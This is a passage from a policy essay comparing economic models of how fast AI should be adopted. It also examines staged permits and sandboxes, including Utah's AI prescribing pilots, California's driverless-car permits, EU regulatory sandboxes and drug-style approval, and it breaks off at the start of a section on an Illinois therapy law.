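The faster-growing technology should be adopted more widely than the slower-growing one for about the first 22 years, and less widely after that. By year 40, the faster-growing technology should be used in 30 percent of sectors and the slower-growing one in 78 percent. It seems odd that people should adopt a better technology more slowly.

Part of the explanation is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so a sector that gets stuck with the technology suffers a loss that increases every year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Delay also gives up a smaller share of the technology's value when growth is fast, because most of that value lies far in the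 future.

This result is sensitive to the discount rate. If only the discount rate in the example changes, from 4 percent to 5, the faster-growing technology should reach every sector in about year 32 and the slower one in about year 36, so faster progress no longer calls for slower adoption. At 4 percent, the example produces such a large reversal partly because the growth rate, 3.8 percent, is so close to the discount rate. The top of Chui and colleagues' range would have put growth at 5.6 percent, which the model cannot handle because the value of the future would be infinite.

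The results also depend on whether damage grows as the technology improves. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman rework the example with damages that stay constant. Adoption is then much quicker, and faster growth always speeds it up. Faster growth also calls for more adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They believe many of the feared harms from AI grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation but less obvious for biased lending, because a system using decades-old statistical methods can treat people just as unfairly.

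The advice to adopt gradually is more robust. It still applies when sectors differ in how well the technology suits them or in how easily they could switch back, and when damages are small.

### Why firms adopt too early, and what a regulator can do

Firms face the same choice as society but bear only part of the damage, so they adopt AI sooner. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a firm's own damage is the square root of the damage to society. If society would lose four times a sector's output, the sector's firms would lose twice their output. Under the published parameters with 3.8 percent growth, firms in about 97 percent of sectors would have adopted AI by year 40, when the best share for society is 30 percent.

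Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so a sector that should wait longest might be among the first to adopt it.

A tax on using the new technology can correct both problems if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. The right yearly tax is the part of the expected damage that firms ignore:

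tax = μλη × (δ − γ) × Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)

Here δ is the damage to society, γ is the part that the firm bears, and Qₙ is the new technology's quality. In the sector where a disaster would cost society four times the sector's output and cost its firms twice their output, the tax starts at about 71 percent of output if growth is 2.6 percent. It falls to 30 percent by year 20 and 12 percent by year 40 as disaster comes to seem less likely. If growth is 3.8 percent, the tax in year 20 would be more than twice the sector's output, which amounts to a ban.

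Such a tax requires the government to estimate damages in each sector. A uniform rate is simpler, but it delays all firms without changing the order in which they adopt AI. It can reach the best outcome only if the sectors where AI is most dangerous to society are also those where it is most dangerous to the firms using it. If the order is exactly reversed, the best a uniform tax can do is prevent every sector from adopting AI until some date and then let them all adopt it at once.

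In that situation a temporary ban can work better. The government lets sectors with low damages choose freely and bars the others until a set date, when people will know more about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that whenever firms bear less than the full damage, some choice of sectors and date improves on no regulation. But a ban can still do harm if it holds back sectors after they could use the technology safely enough, or if it leaves out some of the sectors that most need to wait. Combining a ban with a uniform tax works better than either alone, because the tax can still slow the sectors that the ban leaves free.

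### Learning by waiting or learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's danger over time, even if nobody uses it. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can often recognize a potential misuse before a technology is widespread. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that this assumption matters a lot, because if people discover harms only by using AI, delay postpones the discovery.

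The model, which Gans set out in a January 2024 draft, has two periods. In the first, society chooses how much of the economy should use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of that period equals the share of the economy using it, so 10 percent adoption gives a 10 percent chance. In the second, society can expand its use of AI or, if adoption is reversible, give it up.

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If society could not learn whether AI is harmful, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent. Now suppose that the chance is 30 percent and that society learns through use. Adopting AI everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period. By the second period, society knows whether AI is harmful and keeps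 it only if it is not. That has a 70 percent chance of yielding a benefit of 1, which is worth 0.63 on average after discounting. Adoption is therefore worthwhile, with an expected net gain of 0.43.

With b for the benefit, d for the damage, and r for the weight on the second period, full and immediate adoption is best when the chance of harm is below:

(1 + r)b / (d + rb)

In the example this comes to about 39 percent. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the algebra in its proof gives a plus.)

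This argument holds only if society can tolerate the damage from a first mistake. If the damage were 100 times the benefit, the highest acceptable probability of harm would be about 1.9 percent, compared with 1 percent without learning. Learning through use still favors earlier adoption, but only for a technology that people already think is very probably safe.

It also depends on being able to reverse adoption. If society must keep using whatever it adopts in the first period, the same 30 percent chance of harm means that it should adopt nothing at all. An optimistic society that puts the chance at 20 percent would adopt AI everywhere if it could not learn from use, but should now begin with about 69 percent of the economy because it cannot undo its choice. A moderately pessimistic society that puts the chance at 27 percent would adopt nothing if it could not learn from use, but should now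 begin with about 45 percent because the chance to learn is worth the risk.

Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives without any adoption, as it does for Acemoglu and Lensman. The four combinations have these effects on early adoption, compared with a world where nobody learns anything:

| How society learns | Society can turn back | Society cannot turn back |
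|---|---|---|
| Through use | More adoption | Less if AI already looked worthwhile; possibly more if it did not |
| In a laboratory or by waiting | No change | Less if AI already looked worthwhile; no change if it did not |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay belongs in the bottom right of the table, and Gans's case for speed belongs in the top left. Which is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory evidence works best when the laboratory resembles the world, as in drug testing, and works poorly when people change their behavior in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

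Some problems with AI systems are found before release, and others only in use. Anthropic learned before the public had access to Claude Mythos that the model could find and exploit old security flaws. Epic's sepsis tool did well in internal tests but failed when hospitals used it. The case for delay is strongest for harms that appear only after people have come to depend on a system, because by the time they learn of the problem, they can no longer correct it. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be such a harm.

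The two assumptions also affect the value of defenses against harm. Better cybersecurity makes adoption safer by reducing the damage AI can do. But if people learn through use and can reverse adoption, it also weakens the case for adopting early to learn, because early discovery would prevent less damage. If people learn in the laboratory and cannot reverse adoption, better defenses allow earlier adoption because a mistake does less harm.

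### A limited trial followed by a decision

One or two hospitals would probably have been enough to reveal the problem with Epic's tool. In Gans's model, a trial that small would reveal almost nothing, because the chance of learning is only as large as the share of the economy taking part. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that small trials are much more informative. They write the chance of learning as:

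chance of learning = (m / k)^a

Here m is the number of testers and k is the number at which learning becomes certain. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means that the first few testers reveal more. (The paper calls these µ₁, κ and α, letters that have other meanings in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula.)

Suppose only a release to the whole population would make learning certain. If the exponent a is 0.5, a trial on 1 percent of people has a 10 percent chance of producing useful information, and a trial on 25 percent has a 50 percent chance. Quadrupling the number of testers only doubles the chance. If a is 0.1, the 1 percent trial already has a 63 percent chance. If a is 1, the chance is proportional to the number of testers, as Gans assumes. As a approaches 0, a handful of testers becomes enough, which is close to learning in a laboratory.

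The model has one developer, many households, and two periods. The developer can sell its product to everyone immediately or try it on a limited number of users and decide later. Each additional user may harm everyone else, for example by helping to polarize politics. The social optimum is to release the product at once if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Otherwise, the best first step is a trial of this size:

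m = k × (aΛN / k)^(1 / (1 − a)), up to a maximum of k

N is the population. Λ is the expected benefit per person of being able to release the product later only if the evidence supports it, divided by the expected net harm from each tester now. Both quantities are adjusted for how much the second period matters. If a is 0.5, k is the whole population and Λ is 0.5, the best trial covers 6.25 percent of people and has a 25 percent chance of producing information.

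A developer would choose a larger trial because it ignores most of the harm to other people and, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, expects less harm than society does. If these two biases double its value of Λ to 1, it would test the product on 25 percent of the population, four times the share that is best for society.

The usual economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm done. Such a tax would lead a developer to make the right choices if it shares society's view of the risk, but not if it is optimistic, because it would then expect to pay very little. If a developer were certain that its product was harmless, the tax would have no effect until after the release.

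The government could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. To get trials of the right size, it would have to tax more optimistic developers at a higher rate. But it cannot observe developers' beliefs, and every developer would have a reason to pretend to be worried. A single tax rate per user avoids this problem, but optimistic and pessimistic developers would then run trials of different sizes, so the tax would be right only on average.

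Taxes fail mainly at getting the size of the trial right. In the second period, once the results are public, even a simple tax works. The government can set it at zero if the product should go ahead, or take all the revenue if it should not. A more complex tax could produce the right trial by taking all the revenue of any developer whose trial was not the best size, but this would in effect be a limit on users.

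Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit testing directly. If the expected harm is too high for immediate release, the regulator caps the number of testers at the socially optimal number. Every developer in the model would prefer to test on more people, so they all test on exactly the permitted number, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. After the trial, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. This achieves the social optimum even when the law caps developers' liability for damage.

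Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which Altman said that the way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn." Their rule would sometimes require him to release a product to a few people first. They also note that a developer may choose a limited release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos under Project Glasswing.

The policy advice has changed along with the model. In a December 2023 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough. In its abstract, they favored combining mandatory testing with liability for harm, which came close to the optimum when testing was cheap. The newer result therefore supports specifically a capped trial followed by a decision, and is weaker evidence for testing requirements in general.

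How well a cap on trial size works also depends on whether the regulator or the developer is more worried. A cap can stop an optimistic developer from testing too widely, but it cannot make a developer run a larger trial than it wants. The assumption that developers are more optimistic than the regulator fits many companies, but it fits Amodei less well, since he delayed his company's next model though no law required it. Guerreiro and colleagues also define the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too fearful, the same procedure will reliably produce trials that are too small and withdraw products that people should have had.

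A trial is useful only if someone can act on the result. Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight when release is irreversible, so in their model the regulator should either allow or forbid the product at the start. This seems too stark, because a trial can still protect people who have not yet started using the product, even if the testers can never give it up. For this reason, Gans finds some early use worthwhile in the irreversible case.

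A regulator would rarely know whether a firm learns about its technology by expanding it or by letting time pass. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together and assume that the firm can never reverse an expansion. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays under the cap. They prove that this rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever extra information the firm has and however much more willing it is than society to take risks.

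The proof relies on the information a firm reveals when it holds back. If a firm that is more willing than society to take risks still expands more slowly than the cap allows, it probably has a good reason, and society gains from its caution. If the firm wants to expand faster, the cap stops it. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the rule later, which makes the rule more credible to firms. But the theorem establishes only the form of the rule. To set the cap, the regulator still has to estimate the benefits, the harms, and how quickly it will learn, and Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about these.

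### What the three models leave out

None of the three main models treats the growth of AI's capability as a choice. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at a fixed rate even if nobody uses it. In Gans's model and that of Guerreiro and colleagues, its capability stays constant. In these models, therefore, limiting use cannot slow research by reducing a developer's income or speed it up by freeing computers for research. None of the models includes harm before adoption, such as an accident during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face, or harm from a company using an AI system to build its successor.

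In all three, harm is also proportional to use, so doubling adoption doubles the damage. This excludes a tipping point where society has handed so much work to AI that it can no longer take it back. Acemoglu and Lensman do let sectors get stuck with AI, but one stuck sector has no effect on the others. In reality, a bank may find it hard to abandon AI because its customers, suppliers and regulators all use it.

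The models also measure harm in the same units as ordinary benefits, so enough extra output can always make up for it. This is reasonable for fraud or lost production but much less so for human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion and the exact form of the damage could greatly change the answer.

Finally, each model has a single government whose rules everyone obeys. The models leave out foreign rivals that catch up during a delay, firms that evade a cap, and countries that learn from a neighbor's mistakes. Gans notes that such learning usually leads countries to experiment too little, since each would rather let another go first. The models also leave out research that reduces the danger, although Gans discusses investment in defenses, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show how their speed limit can allow for technology that becomes safer with time.

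*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) includes several of these missing pieces. Gan, a different economist from Gans, models a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research, and safety research. The model runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in its example. The kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman describe would help little in that time. At their rate, 18 months without a disaster would lower an estimated 20 percent chance of disaster only to about 19 percent.

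Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the danger below about 1 percent a month without delaying development by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. At the assumed productivity of safety research, bringing the danger down to the limit would take at least 17 months, even if the company devoted all its computing power to the task.

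In one of Gan's plans, the company would first devote everything to safety and then repeat the full-speed development path, using its larger stock of computers to continue safety research alongside it. If safety research were just productive enough for both promises to hold, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 8 percent. Customers would lose all the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over the full five years.

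In this plan, safety research slows deployment because customers and safety researchers need the same computers, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman treat slower deployment as the source of safety. Gan's numbers are no better supported than theirs, since they rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also models the rival only as a fixed deadline that does not react to what the company does. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, and if the improvement is small enough, no policy could satisfy both promises.

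## Permits that widen in stages

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a capped trial followed by a decision, and a few governments already do something similar. Utah lets AI systems handle certain prescriptions, with supervision that relaxes as the number of cases grows. California has had separate permits for testing and deploying driverless cars since 2018. The EU has told all 27 member states to set up supervised trials, but this has produced little so far.

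A staged permit specifies who may use the system, for which tasks, and with what supervision. It also specifies the evidence required to move to the next stage and the events that return the system to an earlier one, because without these the permit would only set a schedule for removing supervision.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved an AI from the start-up Nolla Health that writes first-time prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The approval relies on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's power to set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs (*Frequently Asked Questions*).

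The permit covers adults in Utah whose acne is not severe. The AI reviews photographs of the face and answers to set questions, then picks from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe pills or anything else outside the list. If a patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, fixed rules known as hard stops require the AI to turn them away or refer them to a human.

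ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample weekly until the pilot ends in October 2027.

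The office's own outline of such pilots is different. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. Reviews are weekly in the second stage, and later reviews use monthly samples of at least 10 percent of prescriptions. Review timing matters because a patient might use the wrong cream for a week instead of a day before a physician noticed.

To leave the first stage, the AI must match the physicians' judgment at least 95 percent of the time and miss no hard stops. The office wants these results over hundreds of cases, which is hard to reconcile with a stage of 100 patients. A company that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage. After a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure, it must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review everything.

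Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes will be mild and easy to reverse. In general, the office demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. But a successful acne trial is weak evidence about how an AI would handle riskier treatments, such as blood thinners.

Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot began. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled that it did not plan to intervene in the state's earlier prescribing pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

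### How much a run of harmless cases proves

Suppose that Nolla's first 100 patients all come through unharmed. If p is the chance of harm in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

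| Cases with no harm | Harm rates ruled out | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% | 90% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% | Practically zero |

After 500 harmless cases, a harm rate of 0.5 percent is still quite possible, and at that rate 100,000 customers would suffer 500 injuries. This may be tolerable if the injury is a rash. It would be a catastrophe if the injury were a stroke, and a regulator worried about a fatal mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases would need about 30,000 cases to rule it out. If physicians looked only at a 10 percent sample, they would need 300,000 prescriptions to review that many. (Patients would presumably report some serious injuries themselves, so sampling isn't the only source of evidence.)

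The agreement rate is easier to measure than harm, but 100 cases are too few to estimate either precisely. An AI that physicians would disagree with in 10 percent of cases has about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement or better on 100 cases.

Assuming that errors are independent favors the AI, because one model is likely to make the same mistake with every patient of a certain kind, whereas a hundred physicians make different mistakes. If only 10 of 500 patients have a condition that the model is prone to mishandle, and none of those 10 is harmed, the trial rules out only harm rates above 26 percent for patients with that condition. Updating the model also weakens the earlier evidence, since the new version may fail in different cases.

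### When a physician catches the mistakes

The calculation assumes that the AI's decisions reach patients, but in the first stage only those a physician approves do. A clean record therefore reflects the physician's judgment as well as the AI's.

Suppose that physicians reviewing an AI's prescriptions catch nine of every ten that would have hurt someone. The harm rate with review is then a tenth of the rate without it. If 100 patients come through unharmed, the state can rule out a harm rate above 3 percent for the AI with physician review, but only above 30 percent for the AI alone, which is how it will prescribe in the next stage.

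The corrections are much better evidence than the absence of injuries, so a regulator should give more weight to the log of disagreements. If the same physicians check those 100 cases for dangerous prescriptions and find none, the state can rule out a rate above about 3.3 percent for the AI, after allowing for the one in ten that they would miss.

Disagreements are still an imperfect measure. Physicians can be wrong, and when a physician changes a prescription, nobody learns what would have happened to the patient without the change. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may also be inclined to accept it. Having reviewers decide before they see the recommendation would help, and having two of them decide independently, as the Utah office describes, helps somewhat. Neither step helps if the reviewers work only from what the AI collected, because they will also lack the answer to any question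 it failed to ask.

Review after the fact has a milder version of the same problem. A physician who spots a bad prescription the next day can call the patient and prevent an injury, which then never enters the record. Harms that develop slowly may not appear until after the permit has widened.

### The refill pilot that came first

Utah's first prescribing pilot has already run into several of these problems. Since January 2026, people in Utah have used Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions originally written by a clinician. It covers about 190 medicines and costs $4 a time, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The list includes blood thinners, antidepressants and heart failure drugs, so a mistaken renewal could do far more damage than a first prescription for the wrong acne cream.

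The patient proves their identity, photographs the label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Physicians were to review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterward, then 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. If no harm occurred, the first 250 cases would rule out harm rates above 1.2 percent, and all 1,250 would rule out rates above 0.24 percent. The contract listed benchmarks for moving to the next stage,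 including how often physicians agreed with the AI, but set no numerical thresholds for them.

Later permits are stricter. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The state also revised Doctronic's terms so that each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and two drugs have come off the list. The separate thresholds are an improvement because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills would have shown very little about antidepressants. The contract sorts its medicines into about nine classes. If those are the groups, the pilot needs about 2,250 reviewed renewals to advance all of them, about nine times as many as before.

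Liability terms have tightened too. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, cited by Nonalgorithmic, found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration. Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), prohibits the company's terms from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it had taken effect. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that physicians were still approving every renewal, so patients were getting the normal standard of care. That was a reasonable defense of the first stage, but the board was worried about the later stages, which were meant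 to let the AI renew prescriptions without a physician.

The early results were mixed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the first five months, when the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the other 9 percent. They thought the AI had been overcautious in 31 percent of the cases it referred. That 91 percent agreement rate would not meet the 95 percent that the state now describes for pilots like Nolla's.

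Nonalgorithmic summarizes less favorable figures for January through September, which journalists obtained from the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 cases, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, that is more than 2 percent of them. A safety concern doesn't mean a patient was injured, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. It also reports 97 percent agreement with physicians, perhaps because it counts agreement differently. But these figures are far from enough to show that serious mistakes are as rare as 1 in 10,000.

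The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers also point out that there is no public evidence that the AI can see a patient's laboratory results or a physician's notes. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. If the AI cannot see the results, more cases will not fix the problem, since it cannot use them to decide which cases to pass to a physician.

Evidence of benefit has been slower to arrive. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Measuring safety first makes sense, but it means that a state deciding early whether to widen a permit must weigh a partly measured risk against a benefit it has hardly measured.

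Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah requires written approval to amend the protocols, so the state should notice if a company adds a new medicine or a new kind of patient, but a change in the underlying model is easier to miss.

### Driverless cars in California

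California's Department of Motor Vehicles has much more experience with staged permits. It issues one permit for testing a self-driving car with a trained driver behind the wheel, another for testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and a third for deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Permits also limit the roads, hours, speeds and weather, so a company can expand gradually within a stage.

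Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through this sequence quickly. Its 2021 deployment permit covered some San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles an hour. The California Public Utilities Commission let it charge fares on similar terms in June 2022. In August 2023, over the objections of the city's fire department, the commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. A Cruise car collided with a fire truck a week later, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

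On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It declared the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given another agency a false report about the crash.

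The suspension worked as a staged permit should, by sending Cruise back to testing with human drivers, which it was still allowed to do. It also showed how much a regulator depends on the company for evidence. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

More crash data would probably not have prevented this. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then, and it later estimated that its cars would have had a similar accident once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even 5 million miles without such an accident would have ruled out only rates above one every 1.7 million miles. The state would have needed at least 30 million miles without one to rule out the highest rate in Cruise's range.

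Crash data show less in the stages when a driver is present, because the driver prevents many of the crashes, just as a physician prevents bad prescriptions. Companies therefore report disengagements, the occasions when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. These can help engineers find faults, but they are a poor way to compare companies, because each company tests on different roads and gives its drivers different instructions about when to intervene.

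Without a driver, crashes do reflect the car's own performance, but a test fleet may not drive far enough to have many. In 2025 the department proposed revised rules that keep the three permits and add a minimum distance for each testing stage, 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that a car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so, which is a little over a year's driving for an average American. This is a reasonable way to screen out cars that drive terribly, but it gives little evidence of whether a car is better than a good driver.

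Deployment finally produces enough miles for a useful comparison. Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and estimated that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is strong evidence about common injuries, even though it comes from the company and depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. But there are too few miles to compare death rates. The United States has about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths, that would rule out only rates above 5.3 per 100 million miles.

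In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night would take about 12 and a half years. A state can't realistically require that proof before deployment, because only a large deployed fleet can drive that far in a reasonable time. It has to let the fleet grow based on evidence about less serious crashes and hope that they predict fatal ones.

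California's three permits remain in force in late 2026. Since July, police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the department. These notices give the state independent evidence of bad driving that didn't end in a crash. The 2025 revision also lets the department restrict a fleet's size, speed or area without suspending its permit, which makes it easier to respond to a moderate problem before it becomes as serious as Cruise's.

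### Europe's regulatory sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in 2024, requires every member state to set up or join at least one regulatory sandbox. Companies may use one to develop, train and test a new AI system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions, under a plan agreed with the national authority. Participation is voluntary and is free for small companies.

Sandboxes appeal to companies mainly because they offer legal certainty. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that a company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act, and can use its sandbox records as evidence that its product complies. It must still pay for any harm it causes others. Without this liability, the people in the trial would bear the losses from a failed test, though some critics think it will deter developers.

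A sandbox works less like a staged permit than the Utah and California programs do. Each participant's plan covers goals, timing, methods and safeguards. An authority could write stages into that plan, but the Act sets no common sequence for allowing a system more users or more autonomy. After leaving the sandbox, a company must follow the ordinary rules for selling its product, which depend on the Act's risk categories.

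EU member states were supposed to have their sandboxes running by August 2, 2026. In May, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the deadline to August 2027, as part of a package that loosened several of the EU's digital rules. Only one of the 27 states had a sandbox in operation at that point, according to The Regulatory Review.

Much of the delay began with the European Commission, which was supposed to adopt detailed rules for the sandboxes but did not publish a draft until December 2025 and was still collecting comments on it in January. Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes states having to design their programs without those rules while also hiring and training staff. A state that moved early risked having to redo its program once the rules were adopted.

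Spain opened its sandbox anyway in 2025, with 12 high-risk AI systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience in guidelines it published for other companies that December. The count of one in 27 originally comes from Deirdre Ahern, a legal scholar who found in August 2025 that five more states were building sandboxes, four intended to and 16 had announced no plans. Some of the five may have opened theirs by May 2026, so the count may be slightly out of date.

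Marcelin warns that as more sandboxes open, states will give their authorities unequal resources, and companies may pick whichever sandbox is least strict. There is also little evidence yet that sandboxes make products safer. Supporters often cite Britain's sandbox for financial technology, where participants raised more money than similar firms outside it. This shows that investors liked the sandbox, but not that customers were better off.

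### Approval before sale

Drug regulation, the best-known alternative, also has stages. In the United States, a company typically tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then up to several hundred, and then several hundred to a few thousand. The difference is that the company cannot sell it to the public until the FDA has reviewed the results and found the drug safe and effective for its intended use.

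| | Utah's pilots | California's driverless cars | EU sandboxes | New drugs in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk during testing | Patients who sign up | Passengers and everyone else on the road | Varies with the plan | Trial volunteers |
| What the results are compared with | Physicians' opinions | Human crash rates | No common standard | Usually a control group |
| When the public can buy it | During the pilot | At the deployment stage | After the sandbox, under the ordinary rules | After approval |

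The biggest advantage of the drug system is the control group. The rule of three works only for harms that would otherwise not occur. People who take blood pressure pills sometimes have strokes whether or not an AI renewed the prescription, so a pilot without a comparison group could double the number of strokes without anyone knowing. Drug trials avoid this by randomly assigning similar patients to the new drug or to something else. Utah could do the same by sending a random half of renewal requests to physicians and comparing what happened to the two groups of patients.

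The same arithmetic applies to drug trials, though. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Products approved before sale therefore still need monitoring afterward, and the approval process delays useful ones by years.

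Drug-style approval also suits a product that stays the same. A pill approved in 1999 has the same ingredients today, while a company may update an AI system every few weeks. The FDA has partly adapted by letting makers of AI medical devices get advance approval for certain planned changes. Trials are a poor fit for driverless cars because other road users cannot volunteer for them, and no trial could be large enough to measure deaths.

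The case for drug-style approval is strongest where a mistake could kill or permanently injure someone and a randomized trial is practical. An AI that starts patients on heart drugs would qualify, but one that recommends acne cream probably wouldn't. Staged permits work better where mistakes show up quickly and people can recover from them.

The two systems also treat late evidence differently. A drug company cannot sell a drug until its trials are finished. Doctronic's first 12-month term was due to end in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state was only just reviewing the company's safety figures in mid-November, with the help of 10 volunteer clinicians.

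## Laws that ban or condition particular uses

Staged permits need a lot of supervision, and few governments could run them for every use of AI. Legislatures more often write rules that apply to everyone. These rules can ban a use, set conditions that a company must meet before the use begins, or require a person to make the final decision.

A ban stops the use until legislators repeal it. Conditions delay it for as long as compliance takes, and some companies will give up because compliance costs too much. A rule that a human must make each decision lets the use begin immediately but limits its speed. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case, they can get through 48 in an eight-hour day, no matter how fast the AI is. But if reviewers speed up by paying less attention, the rule barely slows the use.

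### Therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly put all three into one short law on AI in therapy, *HB1806* (2025), which became *Public Act 104-0054* on August 1, 2025.

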